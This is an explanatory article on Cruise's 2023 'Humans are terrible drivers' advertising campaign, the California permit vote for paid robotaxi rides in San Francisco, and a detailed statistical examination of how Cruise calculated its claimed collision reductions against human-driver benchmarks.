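# Cruise's 2023 "Humans are terrible drivers" campaign and its safety claims

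## Cruise, the San Francisco permit vote and the July 2023 advertisement

On 13 July 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi (driverless taxi) company, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headlined "Humans are terrible drivers". It was the best-known part of a campaign in which Cruise told the public that its cars were already safer than human drivers. Four weeks later, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in the city, which challenged the campaign's safety message.

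### One company, two state permits

Cruise was founded in 2013. General Motors bought it in 2016 and owned 79 percent of it, according to Dan Luu, a programmer who summarised a law firm's report on the October crash. Cruise lost $611 million in the second quarter of 2023, according to *The California Public Utilities Commission Must Reject Robotaxi Expansion*, a statement from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group opposed to the permit. To bring in that much revenue, Cruise would need far more cars than it had on the road. Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) gave the local fleet as 300 cars at night and 100 by day, while Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, was telling investors that a city like San Francisco could absorb several thousand.

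What those cars could do in mid-2023 depended on whether anyone sat at the wheel and whether anyone paid. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) sets out three permissions that Cruise held before the vote:

- paid rides with nobody at the wheel, in limited areas of the city, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.;
- free rides with nobody at the wheel, throughout the city, at any hour;
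- paid rides with a safety driver, throughout the city, at any hour.

The limited area covered roughly 30 percent of the city's streets, according to Planetizen's *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (2023). Some press reports that summer mistakenly said Cruise could charge only in daylight, when it could charge only at night. Driverless Cruise cars could already carry passengers anywhere in San Francisco at noon, but Cruise couldn't charge for those rides.

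Two state agencies had to agree before that could change. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first judges whether a car can drive itself safely on public roads, and approves the places, hours, speeds and weather in which it may do so. The CPUC then decides whether the company may carry passengers in that car and charge them. When Cruise asked the CPUC for the wider permit in December 2022, the DMV had already approved the whole city and lifted its exclusion of steep hills and roundabouts, as Cruise (2022) pointed out in the request. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, the company's place in the CPUC programme lapses automatically.

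San Francisco could not grant or deny a permit itself. Its transit agency, SFMTA, could write parking tickets, according to The Standard's *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo to Turn Over Safety Data* (2023), but state law offered no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. City officials complained about this gap in *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), a filing led by SFMTA. The city could argue before the CPUC, but CPUC staff decided that its formal protest didn't qualify as a protest, since the rules bar objections that reopen a settled decision or rest purely on policy. Staff treated it as a comment instead.

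### What the city objected to

City officials complained less about crashes than about cars that stopped in traffic lanes, held up buses and light rail, and drove into places where emergency crews were working. In January 2023 a Cruise car entered a fire scene, and a firefighter stopped it by banging on its hood and smashing its window. In March two Cruise cars drove through closure tape after a storm, and one became tangled in fallen transit power lines. The SFMTA filing listed 18 written reports from fire department staff, most of them about Cruise and the rest about Waymo, the Alphabet company that was seeking the same permission.

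The city's count of incidents involving driverless Cruise cars rose from about 14 a month in the last seven months of 2022 to about 38 a month in the first four months of 2023. Officials thought the true number was much larger, because most people who get stuck behind a stalled car never report it. But they had not divided the count by miles driven, and Cruise was growing very fast. Richter, in *Full Commercialization of Robotaxis Arrives in San Francisco*, quotes Vogt's figure of 49 percent average monthly growth in rides over six months. The number of incidents per mile may therefore have stayed the same or even fallen. Still, the total number of blocked engines mattered more to fire crews than the rate per mile, and the city feared that a much larger fleet would block many more of them.

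Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson voiced the complaint most publicly. "They're not ready for prime time," she said in an interview that June, carried in Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*. She described cars running over hoses and blocking fire engines. At a CPUC hearing in August, she said her crews could not be minding a robotaxi "when we've got ladders to throw". Michigan Public (2023) reported the remark and a tally of nearly 75 obstructed rescue operations. Other reports from the same week give 55, or "more than 50", and the reports cover different periods.

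The transport officials wanted the CPUC to restrict Cruise's service rather than take the cars off the road. They wanted it to keep paid driverless rides out of downtown and rush hours, let the fleet grow in steps, and make Cruise publish data on its unplanned stops before each step. Cruise replied in February 2023 that the DMV was responsible for the car's technical performance, that the city was responsible for traffic enforcement, and that the rest was an attempt to reopen rules the CPUC had already made. Cruise was largely right about the procedure, and the CPUC later took much the same view. But this left it unclear who should decide questions such as how many incidents involving fire engines were acceptable.

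### The advertisement of 13 July

The CPUC first planned to vote in late June. A day before the vote, it postponed it to 13 July, citing "further review" (Tech Brew, 2023), and it later postponed it again to 10 August. The agency told Curry (2023), in *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco*, that a commissioner had asked for the second postponement, but it gave no reason. In the same week, protesters were disabling robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

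Cruise's advertisement therefore came out on the day the commissioners had been due to vote. A company spokesperson told the trade paper *Automotive News* that the advertisements were part of a push ahead of the vote, according to Posky, in *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized*. That general account does not establish whether Cruise booked the pages with the original voting date in mind. The advertisements ran in the *New York Times* and three California papers, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the state capital's *Sacramento Bee*, according to the summary of TechCrunch's report in Times News' *Cruise, Waymo Criticize Humans' Bad Driving Skills* (2023).

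*Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (Dnistran, 2023) gives the fullest description of the page. Cruise wrote below the red headline that 42,795 Americans had died in car crashes the year before, and that its cars had been in 92 percent fewer collisions "as the primary contributor". It added that its cars never drive distracted, drowsy or drunk. Posky also reports a line about the millions of accidents that human drivers cause each year and the sentence "Cruise driverless cars are designed to save lives."

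"Primary contributor" is Cruise's own term for the party that contributed more to a collision, and Cruise itself decided which party that was in collisions involving its cars. The 92 percent figure came from the company's comparison of its first million miles with nobody at the wheel with human driving. The same comparison showed 54 percent fewer collisions overall, but Cruise used the larger figure in its advertisement.

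None of this was a new theme for the company. Fortune had headlined an interview with Vogt in March 2023 with the words "Humans are so bad at driving", and in an April post about its safety record Cruise opened with road deaths and went on to offer "a driverless future with fewer collisions". The advertisement compressed that case onto one page. Written out, with the conclusion that the company drew from it in public, it goes roughly like this:

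1. Human drivers kill a great many people, 42,795 in the United States in 2022.
2. Cruise's cars cause far fewer collisions than human drivers do, and they cannot be drunk, drowsy or distracted.
3. So replacing human driving with Cruise's driving would save lives, and each delay in doing so costs some.

Cruise spokesman Drew Pusateri said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* that officials should be looking for ways to "reverse the horrific status quo on our roads" instead of "blocking a critical ...". The version sent to *Automotive News* added that pedestrian deaths had reached their highest level in 40 years, often through preventable human error, and that the public deserved to know about a technology that might help.

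The advertisement raises a serious argument. A regulator who counts only the harm robotaxis do, and not the harm they might prevent, will be too slow to approve a safer car, and the people who die in the meantime cannot testify at a hearing. Nicholson accepted part of this argument. KTVU's *SF fire chief says autonomous vehicles aren't ready for prime time* quotes her as appreciating that the cars meant "no drunk drivers, no speeding". Joan Claybrook, a former head of the federal road safety agency, made no such concession and called the advertisement unscrupulous.

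But the first step is about deaths and the second is about collisions, most of which kill nobody, so the conclusion also assumes that a car which causes fewer collisions causes fewer deaths, in roughly the same proportion. That is plausible, but the advertisement's figures don't establish it. The claim about delay has a separate weakness. Cruise could already run driverless cars across the whole city without charging passengers, and the CPUC was holding up only the fares. Fares would pay for more cars, which would replace more human driving, so delay could still lead to more deaths if the second step is true, but much less directly than "blocking a critical technology" suggests.

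The advertisement also did not address the city's main complaint, because a car with an excellent collision record can still block a firehouse driveway.

Waymo was making a similar case that week, in a milder tone. *Past the limit* (2023), which Waymo published on 11 July, used the speeds of traffic around its cars in San Francisco and Phoenix over ten days to study how often human drivers speed. Waymo found vehicles speeding 47 percent of the time in Phoenix and about a third of the time on San Francisco streets with limits of 25 and 30 miles per hour, as Government Technology reported. "Unlike humans," Waymo wrote, its system is designed to follow the speed limit. Claims about how humans drive and how Waymo designs its cars are easier to defend than a percentage comparing collisions between human drivers and Waymo's cars. Waymo was at least as blunt as Cruise about the postponement, though,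 saying in a statement that "every single day of delay" had critical effects on road safety.

### The vote of 10 August

The commissioners approved both companies' requests three to one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Cruise could now charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, and the CPUC set no limit on the number of cars.

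The commissioners' reasons, given in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), have little to do with the advertisement's argument. Rules dating from 2020 required Cruise to hold a DMV permit and submit a complete and reasonable plan for protecting its passengers, and it had done both. The rules set no threshold for past performance, so the commissioners did not have to decide whether Cruise's cars crashed less than human drivers. They still remarked that Cruise had "a good safety record", citing five collisions under its paid driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. They also called the blocked streets and fire scenes hazardous, but left them to a later rulemaking on data.

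San Francisco had submitted its own estimate that Cruise had about 5 injury crashes per million miles, against a national average of 0.8 injuries per million miles. The commissioners declined to rely on it. They noted that it was based on four crashes in about 790,000 miles, that a safety driver had been in the car in three of the four, and that the Cruise car had been rear-ended in three of the four. They thought this was too few miles for a sound comparison with a national average. Cruise's 92 percent figure was based on a million miles. On the day of the vote, four weeks after Cruise had told newspaper readers how its cars compared with human drivers, Commissioner John Reynolds said that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against that standard. Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer whom Consumer Watchdog had urged to step aside, added that he believed in the technology's potential to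 make roads safer.

It is unclear whether the advertisement helped Cruise. The resolution doesn't mention it, and CPUC staff had already set out the legal case for approving Cruise's request in a draft circulated in May, two months before the advertisement ran. But a written resolution can't show everything that influenced the commissioners, and two postponements suggest that approval was not a formality. On 16 August the city asked the CPUC to suspend the approvals while it sought a rehearing. The San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023) announced the motion the next day.

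## How Cruise calculated its safety percentages

The advertisement claimed 92 percent fewer collisions in which Cruise's car was the primary contributor. Cruise (2023) had published that figure in April, in a post titled *Cruise's Safety Record Over 1 Million Driverless Miles*, along with claims of 54 percent fewer collisions overall and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. All three figures compared Cruise's cars with human drivers in similar conditions. The cars had driven the million miles in the fifteen months to February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco, and had been in 36 collisions.

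Cruise calculated each percentage by dividing its collisions per million miles by the human benchmark for the same kind of collision, then subtracting the result from one. Cruise had driven one million miles, so its rate was the same as its collision count. The first percentage, 54 percent fewer collisions, doesn't seem to match Cruise's own figures. Cruise put the human rate at one collision in "fewer than 20,000 miles", or slightly more than 50 per million. Its 36 collisions are 28 percent fewer than 50. To get 54 percent, Cruise must have counted only about 23 collisions.

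### The collisions that Cruise left out

The other 13 were presumably light contacts. Cruise's sensors can detect "the lightest tap of a hand", which a human driver would rarely report, so Cruise screened its collisions before comparing them. Waymo (2023) suggested a similar approach in its report on its first million driverless miles. It proposed counting only events that human drivers would typically report, and two of its own events qualified. The principle is sound, because counting contacts that human drivers don't report would make driverless cars look worse by comparison.

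It is harder to judge how Cruise applied the principle, because the company described two different tests. One was whether a human driver would have reported the collision. The other was whether the instruments in the human drivers' cars would have detected it, based on the car's movement, its airbags and any official collision report. The human benchmark came from cars with these instruments, which recorded crashes that the driver may never have reported. The detection test is therefore fair, but the reporting test would unfairly remove unreported bumps from Cruise's total while leaving them in the humans' total.

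The count of 23 suggests that Cruise leaned towards the fair test. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of 141 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 35.5 percent. At that rate, about 13 of Cruise's 36 collisions would have counted, rather than 23. This is weak evidence, because their sample includes crashes after the first million miles and crashes of cars with safety drivers.

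Cruise's human benchmark also counts events that robotaxi companies don't have to report to the federal government, such as curb strikes and road departures that damage nothing. These are among the mildest events on the benchmark's severity scale, which are also the most frequent. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who all work for Waymo, examined the scale in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. They concluded that the human rate was probably inflated to some degree, but they couldn't say by how much.

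### Why Cruise did not use the national average

Cruise wanted its own benchmark because it thought the usual one made human drivers look safer than they are. Dividing the miles Americans drove in 2021 by the number of collisions on record gives one collision per 515,000 miles, or about 2 per million. Cruise pointed out that at this rate, the average driver, who drives 11,000 miles a year, would have one collision every 45 years, even counting fender benders.

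The company gave good reasons for thinking this absurd. About 90 percent of reported collisions involve more than one vehicle, so a rate per vehicle must count most of them at least twice. Drivers never report many of their minor collisions. The national mileage also includes many miles on quiet rural roads and highways. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, warned against the same errors and cited a federal estimate that drivers fail to report 60 percent of damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes. The corrections are ordinary, though these researchers work for Waymo and so share Cruise's interest in a benchmark that doesn't understate human crashes.

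Even with these corrections, police records give rates far below the benchmark Cruise finally adopted, 64.9 crashes per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues counted vehicles instead of crashes, left out highways, and added an estimate for unreported crashes, which gave about 9 per million miles nationally and 10.5 in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is probably too low, because California doesn't require police departments to send damage-only crashes to the state database. According to Kusano and colleagues, an earlier study that put instruments in people's own cars and followed their driving on all kinds of road found 20.2 per million miles. Instrumented cars therefore seem to record roughly twice as many crashes as corrected police records do. The remaining threefold difference must come from dense streets, the kind of driver, and the way Cruise's researchers counted crashes.

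### Two fleets and a merged rate

Cruise based its benchmark on 5.6 million miles that ridehail drivers covered in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes the two fleets that supplied the data. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute followed 1,149 cars for 5.4 million miles, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute followed 89 cars, with more precise instruments, for about 416,000 miles. Some cars belonged to both fleets, so the researchers could check one set of instruments against the other. Maven, a General Motors subsidiary, owned the University of Michigan fleet and part of the Virginia Tech fleet.

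Michigan's fleet had 36.2 crashes per million miles and Virginia Tech's had 50.5. The merged rate of 64.9 can be correct even though it is higher than both, because each set of instruments may miss some crashes. The shared cars show how many each set misses.

For example, suppose both systems watch the same cars, each records 10 crashes, and 6 crashes appear on both lists. Each system caught 6 of the 10 crashes the other found, so each seems to catch about 60 percent of crashes, and the real total should be about 10 divided by 0.6, or 17. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* discloses that Cruise developed the statistical model that combined the real fleets' data. That model is more elaborate than this example, but it corrects for missed crashes in a similar way. For the 64.9 figure to be right, Michigan's instruments must have missed about 44 percent of crashes and Virginia Tech's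 about 22 percent.

The merged rate therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers matched the two lists. Chen and Shladover suspect that the researchers counted some crashes twice because their records didn't quite line up. If two of the unmatched crashes on one list in the invented example are the same events as two on the other, the overlap rises from 6 to 8 and the estimated total falls from 17 to 12.5. A small matching error has such a large effect because it adds crashes that never happened and also makes the instruments seem to miss more crashes than they do.

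Chen and Shladover also couldn't follow how the researchers decided which crashes had happened inside San Francisco. The researchers had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of the city but chose a different, higher rate for the whole city. Either the higher rate or the double counting would make human drivers look worse and Cruise look better. Chen and Shladover say only that the double counting may have happened, and they don't estimate the size of either effect.

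Virginia Tech's rate is also based on 21 crashes. With so few, the true rate could be from about 31 to 77 per million, so chance alone could explain the difference from Michigan's rate.

UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* describes its aim as a crash rate for ridehail drivers on dense, low-speed city streets. Ridehail drivers are a sensible comparison for a company that wants to replace them, but in April Cruise had written that its cars outperformed "the average human driver in San Francisco". Chen and Shladover note that ridehail drivers are younger than the city's drivers in general, are more often male, and drive for longer hours, all of which raises their risk.

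Outsiders could not examine any of this during the campaign because the study did not appear until 27 September 2023, eleven weeks after the advertisement and seven weeks after the CPUC's vote. On the same day, Cruise (2023) revised its percentages to 65, 94 and 74, all better for Cruise than before, and described the April benchmarks as "coarse estimates".

### Working back to the counts

The September post gives exact benchmarks of 64.9 crashes per million miles overall, 32.45 as the primary contributor, and 11.76 with a meaningful risk of injury. Over one million miles, the only counts of Cruise's own collisions that fit these benchmarks and the September percentages are 23 overall, 2 as the primary contributor, and 3 with a meaningful risk of injury. An overall count of 22 or 24 would have changed the 65 percent figure to 66 or 63 percent.

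These counts are inferred, but IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record* confirms one of them. It reports from Cruise's catalogue that the company considered its car the primary contributor in 2 of the 36 collisions.

The same three counts also produce the April percentages, if the April benchmarks were about 50, 25 and 11 crashes per million miles. In that case, Cruise's record stayed the same between April and September while the human benchmarks got worse. The April benchmarks look very much like rates from single fleets. Virginia Tech's fleet had 50.5 crashes per million miles, and half of that is about 25. Michigan's fleet had 60 of the more serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, or 11.1 per million. If that is where the benchmarks came from, Cruise took its overall benchmark from the fleet with the higher crash rate and its injury benchmark from the larger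 fleet.

Counts as small as 2 and 3 depend a great deal on luck. The usual way to allow for this is a 95 percent Poisson interval, which Kusano and colleagues also use. For a count of 2 it runs from 0.2 to 7.2. If the true average were 0.2 per million miles, two or more collisions would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 7.2, two or fewer would turn up just as rarely. Applied to the April figures, the intervals look like this:

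| Measure | Cruise's count (inferred) | 95% range | April benchmark (inferred) | Cruise's claim | Range of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 23 | 14.6 to 34.5 | 50 | 54% fewer | 31% to 71% fewer |
| Primary contributor | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 25 | 92% fewer | 71% to 99% fewer |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 11 | 73% fewer | 20% to 94% fewer |

These ranges treat the benchmark as exactly right, so they are too narrow. Even so, none of them reaches zero, and luck on Cruise's side alone is an unlikely explanation for any of the three results. Cruise's choices about what to count, and what to compare it with, matter more for the overall figure:

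| Human benchmark, crashes per million miles | With 23 Cruise collisions | With all 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged rate, 64.9 | 65% fewer | 45% fewer |
| Virginia Tech fleet, 50.5 | 54% fewer | 29% fewer |
| Michigan fleet, 36.2 | 36% fewer | about equal |

Comparing all 36 collisions with Michigan's rate is too harsh on Cruise, because it counts every contact Cruise's sensors detected, while the Michigan fleet's instruments probably missed many. If only the 23 are counted, Cruise has a lower rate than both fleets. But even 23 collisions would be more than twice the human rate of 10.5 per million from corrected San Francisco police records. Kusano and colleagues thought the benchmarks differed too much for anyone to draw conclusions about minor crashes yet. Waymo's cars also looked worse than humans in San Francisco on the police-based benchmark, though chance could explain the difference. The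 "54 percent fewer" claim therefore depends on accepting the instrumented study and trusting a filter that outsiders couldn't check.

### Who contributed more

Cruise judged responsibility for its own cars' collisions case by case. It attributed two collisions mainly to its own car. In one, the car failed to recognise that a van was turning right, and in the other, it left too little room while merging into a lane occupied by a utility truck.

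Cruise assumed that human drivers were the primary contributor in half of their crashes. In its September post, it justified this by citing national figures of 1.8 vehicles per crash and the principle that one party in a two-vehicle crash is generally the main cause. One responsible vehicle out of every 1.8 would be 56 percent, so assuming half, if anything, slightly favors the human drivers. Cruise added that its review of the Virginia Tech crashes had put the human driver's share slightly above half, although that fleet recorded only 21 crashes.

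The comparison is problematic because it sets an assumption about human drivers against Cruise's own judgments about its cars. In the only collision in the million miles that led to a reported injury, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car came straight through from a turn-only lane, at more than 40 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. The police held the other driver responsible, so Cruise had good grounds for not counting its car as the primary contributor. But it also recalled its software and made the car more defensive in such turns. Someone else could reasonably have judged the Cruise car to be the primary contributor. Cruise counted only two such collisions, and a third would have lowered its figure from 92 percent to 88 percent.

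The two don't include a clearer case of Cruise's fault, in which a Cruise car misread the movement of a long bus, braked too late and hit it from behind. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, published a recall report about the crash. Cruise installed the fix on 25 March 2023, after the million miles had ended in February but before the April post.

Outside researchers attributed a somewhat larger share of crashes to Cruise's cars than Cruise did. Teoh and colleagues examined 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and thought the Cruise car was the primary contributor in 6 and possibly in 3 more. That is 15 to 22 percent, compared with 2 of 23, or 9 percent, in Cruise's own count. Nearly all of the crashes they examined happened in 2023, so most probably fall outside the first million miles. Still, if their percentages applied to Cruise's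 23 collisions, the Cruise car would have been the primary contributor in three to five instead of two.

The assumption about human drivers is also questionable. Chen and Shladover tabulated Uber's reports to the CPUC for 2020, in which the "primary collision factor" in San Francisco crashes was "driver primarily" in 22.9 percent of cases, "claimant primarily" in 54.8 percent, and undetermined in the rest. They don't define these labels, but "driver" presumably means the Uber driver and "claimant" the other party, who is seeking compensation. The driver's share would be 29 percent if the undetermined cases were excluded, and 45 percent if the driver was to blame in all of them.

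So the 22.9 percent figure doesn't show that Cruise's assumption was wrong. Uber also had an obvious reason to blame the claimant, but that makes the figure a better comparison than a flat 50 percent in one respect, because both companies were reporting on their own side.

The claim holds up fairly well against any one of these doubts, but less well against all of them together. Using Uber's 22.9 percent instead of one-half lowers the September benchmark from 32.45 to 14.9 collisions per million miles, and Cruise's advantage from 94 percent to 87. Also using Michigan's lower crash rate reduces the benchmark to about 8.3 and the advantage to 76 percent. With a third collision in Cruise's count, luck could then explain the difference, even though the advantage would still be 64 percent. The evidence supports the claim that Cruise had far fewer of these collisions than ridehail drivers much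 better than it supports the 92 percent figure.

### The risk of injury

In April, Cruise defined a meaningful risk of injury as a need for medical examination or treatment. In September it gave a more mechanical rule that counted any crash at or above the second-mildest severity level in the human study, even if nobody was hurt. The threshold was 5 miles per hour, chosen to suit what Michigan's instruments could record.

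Of the three benchmarks, this one has the most reliable human data. Michigan's fleet had 60 such crashes and Virginia Tech's had 6. In the cars that carried both sets of instruments, the records of these crashes didn't conflict, so Cruise could add the two counts without estimating missing crashes with a model. Even if Michigan had also recorded all six of Virginia Tech's crashes, removing the duplicates would only change the result from 74 percent to 72 percent.

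Cruise's count of three is less reliable because Cruise and the human study treated collisions with pedestrians and cyclists differently. According to the September post, the human study automatically put any such crash in one of the more serious categories. Five of Cruise's 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles, so Cruise must have left at least two of them out of its count. It had a reasonable case for doing so, because in all five the person touched a stationary Cruise car, nobody reported an injury, and the human study's instruments might well have missed similar contacts. But if Cruise left out all five, applying the human study's rule would raise the count from three to eight. Cruise's advantage would then be 32 percent, which could be due entirely to luck.

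## Whether the evidence supported the advertisement

Cruise's percentages were about collisions, but the advertisement used them in an argument about deaths. Critics attacked that argument within days. Joan Claybrook, the former road safety chief, objected to Cruise using road deaths "for self-promotion of an unproven and unsafe product", as Dnistran reported. Road safety campaigners routinely cite deaths, so her objection depends on whether the cars were "unproven and unsafe". If they did prevent deaths, Cruise could fairly cite the death toll. As evidence that the cars were unsafe, Claybrook cited the havoc city officials had described, including blocked streets and hampered firefighting. Those are real harms, but they don't show whether Cruise's cars hit people more or less often than human drivers do.

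### The alternatives Cruise left out

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and the main author of a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, criticised the advertisement's logic in *AV Safety and the False Dilemma Fallacy* (2023), posted on his blog Safe Autonomy three days after the advertisement ran. He argued that the industry was offering a false choice between human drivers who kill people and immature robotaxis that don't drink but make other mistakes. This choice left out automatic emergency braking, which he thought was already doing far more for safety, as well as public transit, traffic calming and seat belts. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) had already made much the same objection to the whole industry.

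The objection is weak against this advertisement if taken literally, because the CPUC was deciding whether Cruise could charge fares, and a refusal wouldn't have put automatic brakes in anyone's car. Koopman's stronger point is that a robotaxi should be compared with a new car that has automatic braking, as well as with the average car on the road. The 42,795 deaths include people killed by drunk drivers, in old cars and on badly designed roads. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, given to a House subcommittee on 26 July, Koopman (2023) wrote that a human driver assisted by a safety-minded computer would probably be safest for at least the next few years.

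He also said he would have found a campaign reasonable if companies had chosen balanced measures in advance, reported on them monthly, and tried to show only that their cars, while still in development, were no worse than human drivers. Cruise had instead published three percentages in April and put the largest in the advertisement.

The main reply on Cruise's side is that delaying self-driving cars could also lead to deaths. Lee (2023), in *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*, argued that companies can improve these cars only on public roads, so delaying them "could easily cost more lives than it saves". Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, modelled this trade-off in 2017 and found that introducing cars when they were only 10 percent safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting for much safer ones, in some scenarios hundreds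 of thousands more.

A 10 percent reduction in deaths can't account for most of that benefit. Ten percent of 42,795 annual deaths is about 4,300, so even if robotaxis replaced every human driver on the first day, they would prevent only about 150,000 deaths over 35 years. Preventing more would require the cars to keep improving, and early deployment to speed up that improvement. The argument also assumes the cars already cause fewer deaths than human drivers, which is what Cruise needed to show.

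### Why a million miles could not settle the question of deaths

Koopman told the subcommittee that no independently vetted data showed automated driving to be safer. This was true of Cruise, which had calculated its own percentages against a benchmark that outsiders couldn't yet examine. In response to the claim that human drivers are terrible, he pointed out that they drive up to 100 million miles between fatal crashes. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* starts from the same 42,795 deaths as the advertisement but calls humans "remarkably safe drivers", because Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, which works out to one death per 75 million miles. Someone driving 11,000 miles a year would take nearly 7,000 years to cover that distance. The death toll is high because Americans drive so much, even though the risk on any one trip is tiny.

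Deaths are a very poor measure of a small fleet's safety because they are so rare. Fortune (2023) quoted Cruise as saying that its cars had driven over a million miles without a death or a life-threatening injury. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would also drive a million miles without a death about 99 percent of the time.

How many miles without a death would be enough? Suppose a robotaxi is exactly as deadly as the average human driver, at one death per 100 million miles. Its chance of completing *n* hundred million miles without a death is *e*⁻ⁿ:

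- after 100 million miles, 37 percent;
- after 200 million miles, 14 percent;
- after 300 million miles, 5 percent.

A company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 470 million. Using the actual 2022 rate of 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles lowers the first figure to about 220 million. Koopman's estimate that Cruise and Waymo needed at least another 97 million or so miles was therefore lenient. By late August 2023, the two companies had driven about 8 million driverless miles combined.

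Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing them might give an earlier answer. Chen and Shladover found the injury data somewhat encouraging. Passengers or others alleged injuries in 24 percent of Uber's San Francisco crashes in 2020, while Cruise reported injuries in 11.8 percent of crashes on its paid driverless rides and in none on its free ones. But a company that reports every light bump will have a low share of injury crashes even if its cars injure people just as often. Cruise's paid rides had about 7.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber. Cruise's figure comes from only two crashes, so it doesn't show that Cruise was worse either.

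### The city's own comparison

San Francisco officials argued the opposite from equally thin data. The CPUC had praised Cruise for only five collisions under its paid driverless permit. In the May 2023 filing, SFMTA and its partner agencies pointed out that Cruise had driven only 87,283 miles under that permit, which is about one collision every 17,500 miles. At that rate, they wrote, an average American driver would have almost one collision a year, which was "hard to describe as a 'good safety record.'"

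The criticism of the CPUC was fair, because the agency had counted crashes without dividing by miles. But in September, Cruise put the human ridehail rate at one crash every 15,414 miles. By that standard, the record the city considered poor was slightly better than a human ridehail driver's.

The city's estimate that Cruise's injury crash rate was 6.3 times the national average has a similar problem. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that national rates are misleading for San Francisco because crash rates vary so much with the driving environment. Teoh and colleagues later put the human rate in the San Francisco urban area, excluding freeways, at 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, which reduces the city's ratio from 6.3 to about 4. Human drivers also fail to report about a third of injury crashes, and including those raises the human rate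 to about 1.9. The city's estimate was based on only four Cruise crashes, so chance could explain the remaining difference.

By mid-August, city officials had themselves accepted that there were too few driverless miles for statistically significant conclusions about crash rates. They told NHTSA this in the City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023), and added that crash rates "do not capture the whole safety story", which had been their main complaint all along.

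### Counting crashes and miles from different driving

Chen and Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, made the most detailed outside comparison, with funding from the California DMV. They used reports from Uber, Waymo and Cruise for San Francisco streets. Uber's human drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles in 2020. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 between September 2022 and August 2023. Cruise's had 58.6 on free rides and 63.9 on paid ones, about four times the Uber rate.

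Chen and Shladover warned that Uber drivers may not have told Uber about all their crashes, while robotaxi companies had to report crashes of any severity to NHTSA. The undercount is probably large, because instruments in the University of Michigan's ridehail fleet recorded 36.2 crashes per million miles in the same city. A mismatch in the Uber data may partly offset it by inflating Uber's crash rate, since the crash count covers the whole city but the mileage covers only trips that both started and ended there.

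The figure for Cruise's free rides, 58.6, has a more basic problem. Chen and Shladover counted crashes by taking all of Cruise's driverless crashes in San Francisco from NHTSA's data and subtracting those on paid rides. But for miles, they used only the 461,045 that Cruise had reported to the CPUC under its permit for free rides. Cruise also drove many driverless miles outside the CPUC's programme. According to SFMTA, it reported 372,544 miles under its DMV driverless testing permit in just six months of 2022. The rate therefore includes crashes from driving whose miles were left out.

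The crash count also looks incomplete. It includes 44 driverless Cruise crashes from March 2022 to August 2023, but Cruise had already reported 36 in its first million driverless miles, which ended in February 2023. The free-ride figure isn't a usable estimate because it is based on too few miles and probably too few crashes.

The figure for paid rides is more reliable, because the 17 crashes and the 266,021 miles both come from Cruise's reports to the CPUC. They give a rate of 63.9 crashes per million miles, though chance alone would allow a true rate from about 37 to 102. Even the low end is more than twice Uber's rate, but differences in reporting could explain that. The result is also a problem for Cruise by its own standard, because its benchmark for human drivers is almost the same, at 64.9. If Cruise had excluded light contacts at the rate it seems to have used for its first million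 miles, about 11 of the 17 crashes would remain, or 41 per million miles. That would be 36 percent fewer than the benchmark, compared with the 65 percent Cruise claimed in September.

### Reading the crash reports

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, read all the driverless crash reports that Waymo and Cruise had filed in California in 2023, along with their earlier ones. He counted 102 crashes in about 6 million miles, most at low speed and apparently the other driver's fault. Cruise had 63 of the crashes in about 4 million miles, or roughly 16 per million miles. That is close to the rate for Uber drivers, even though Cruise had to report minor contacts that an Uber driver might ignore.

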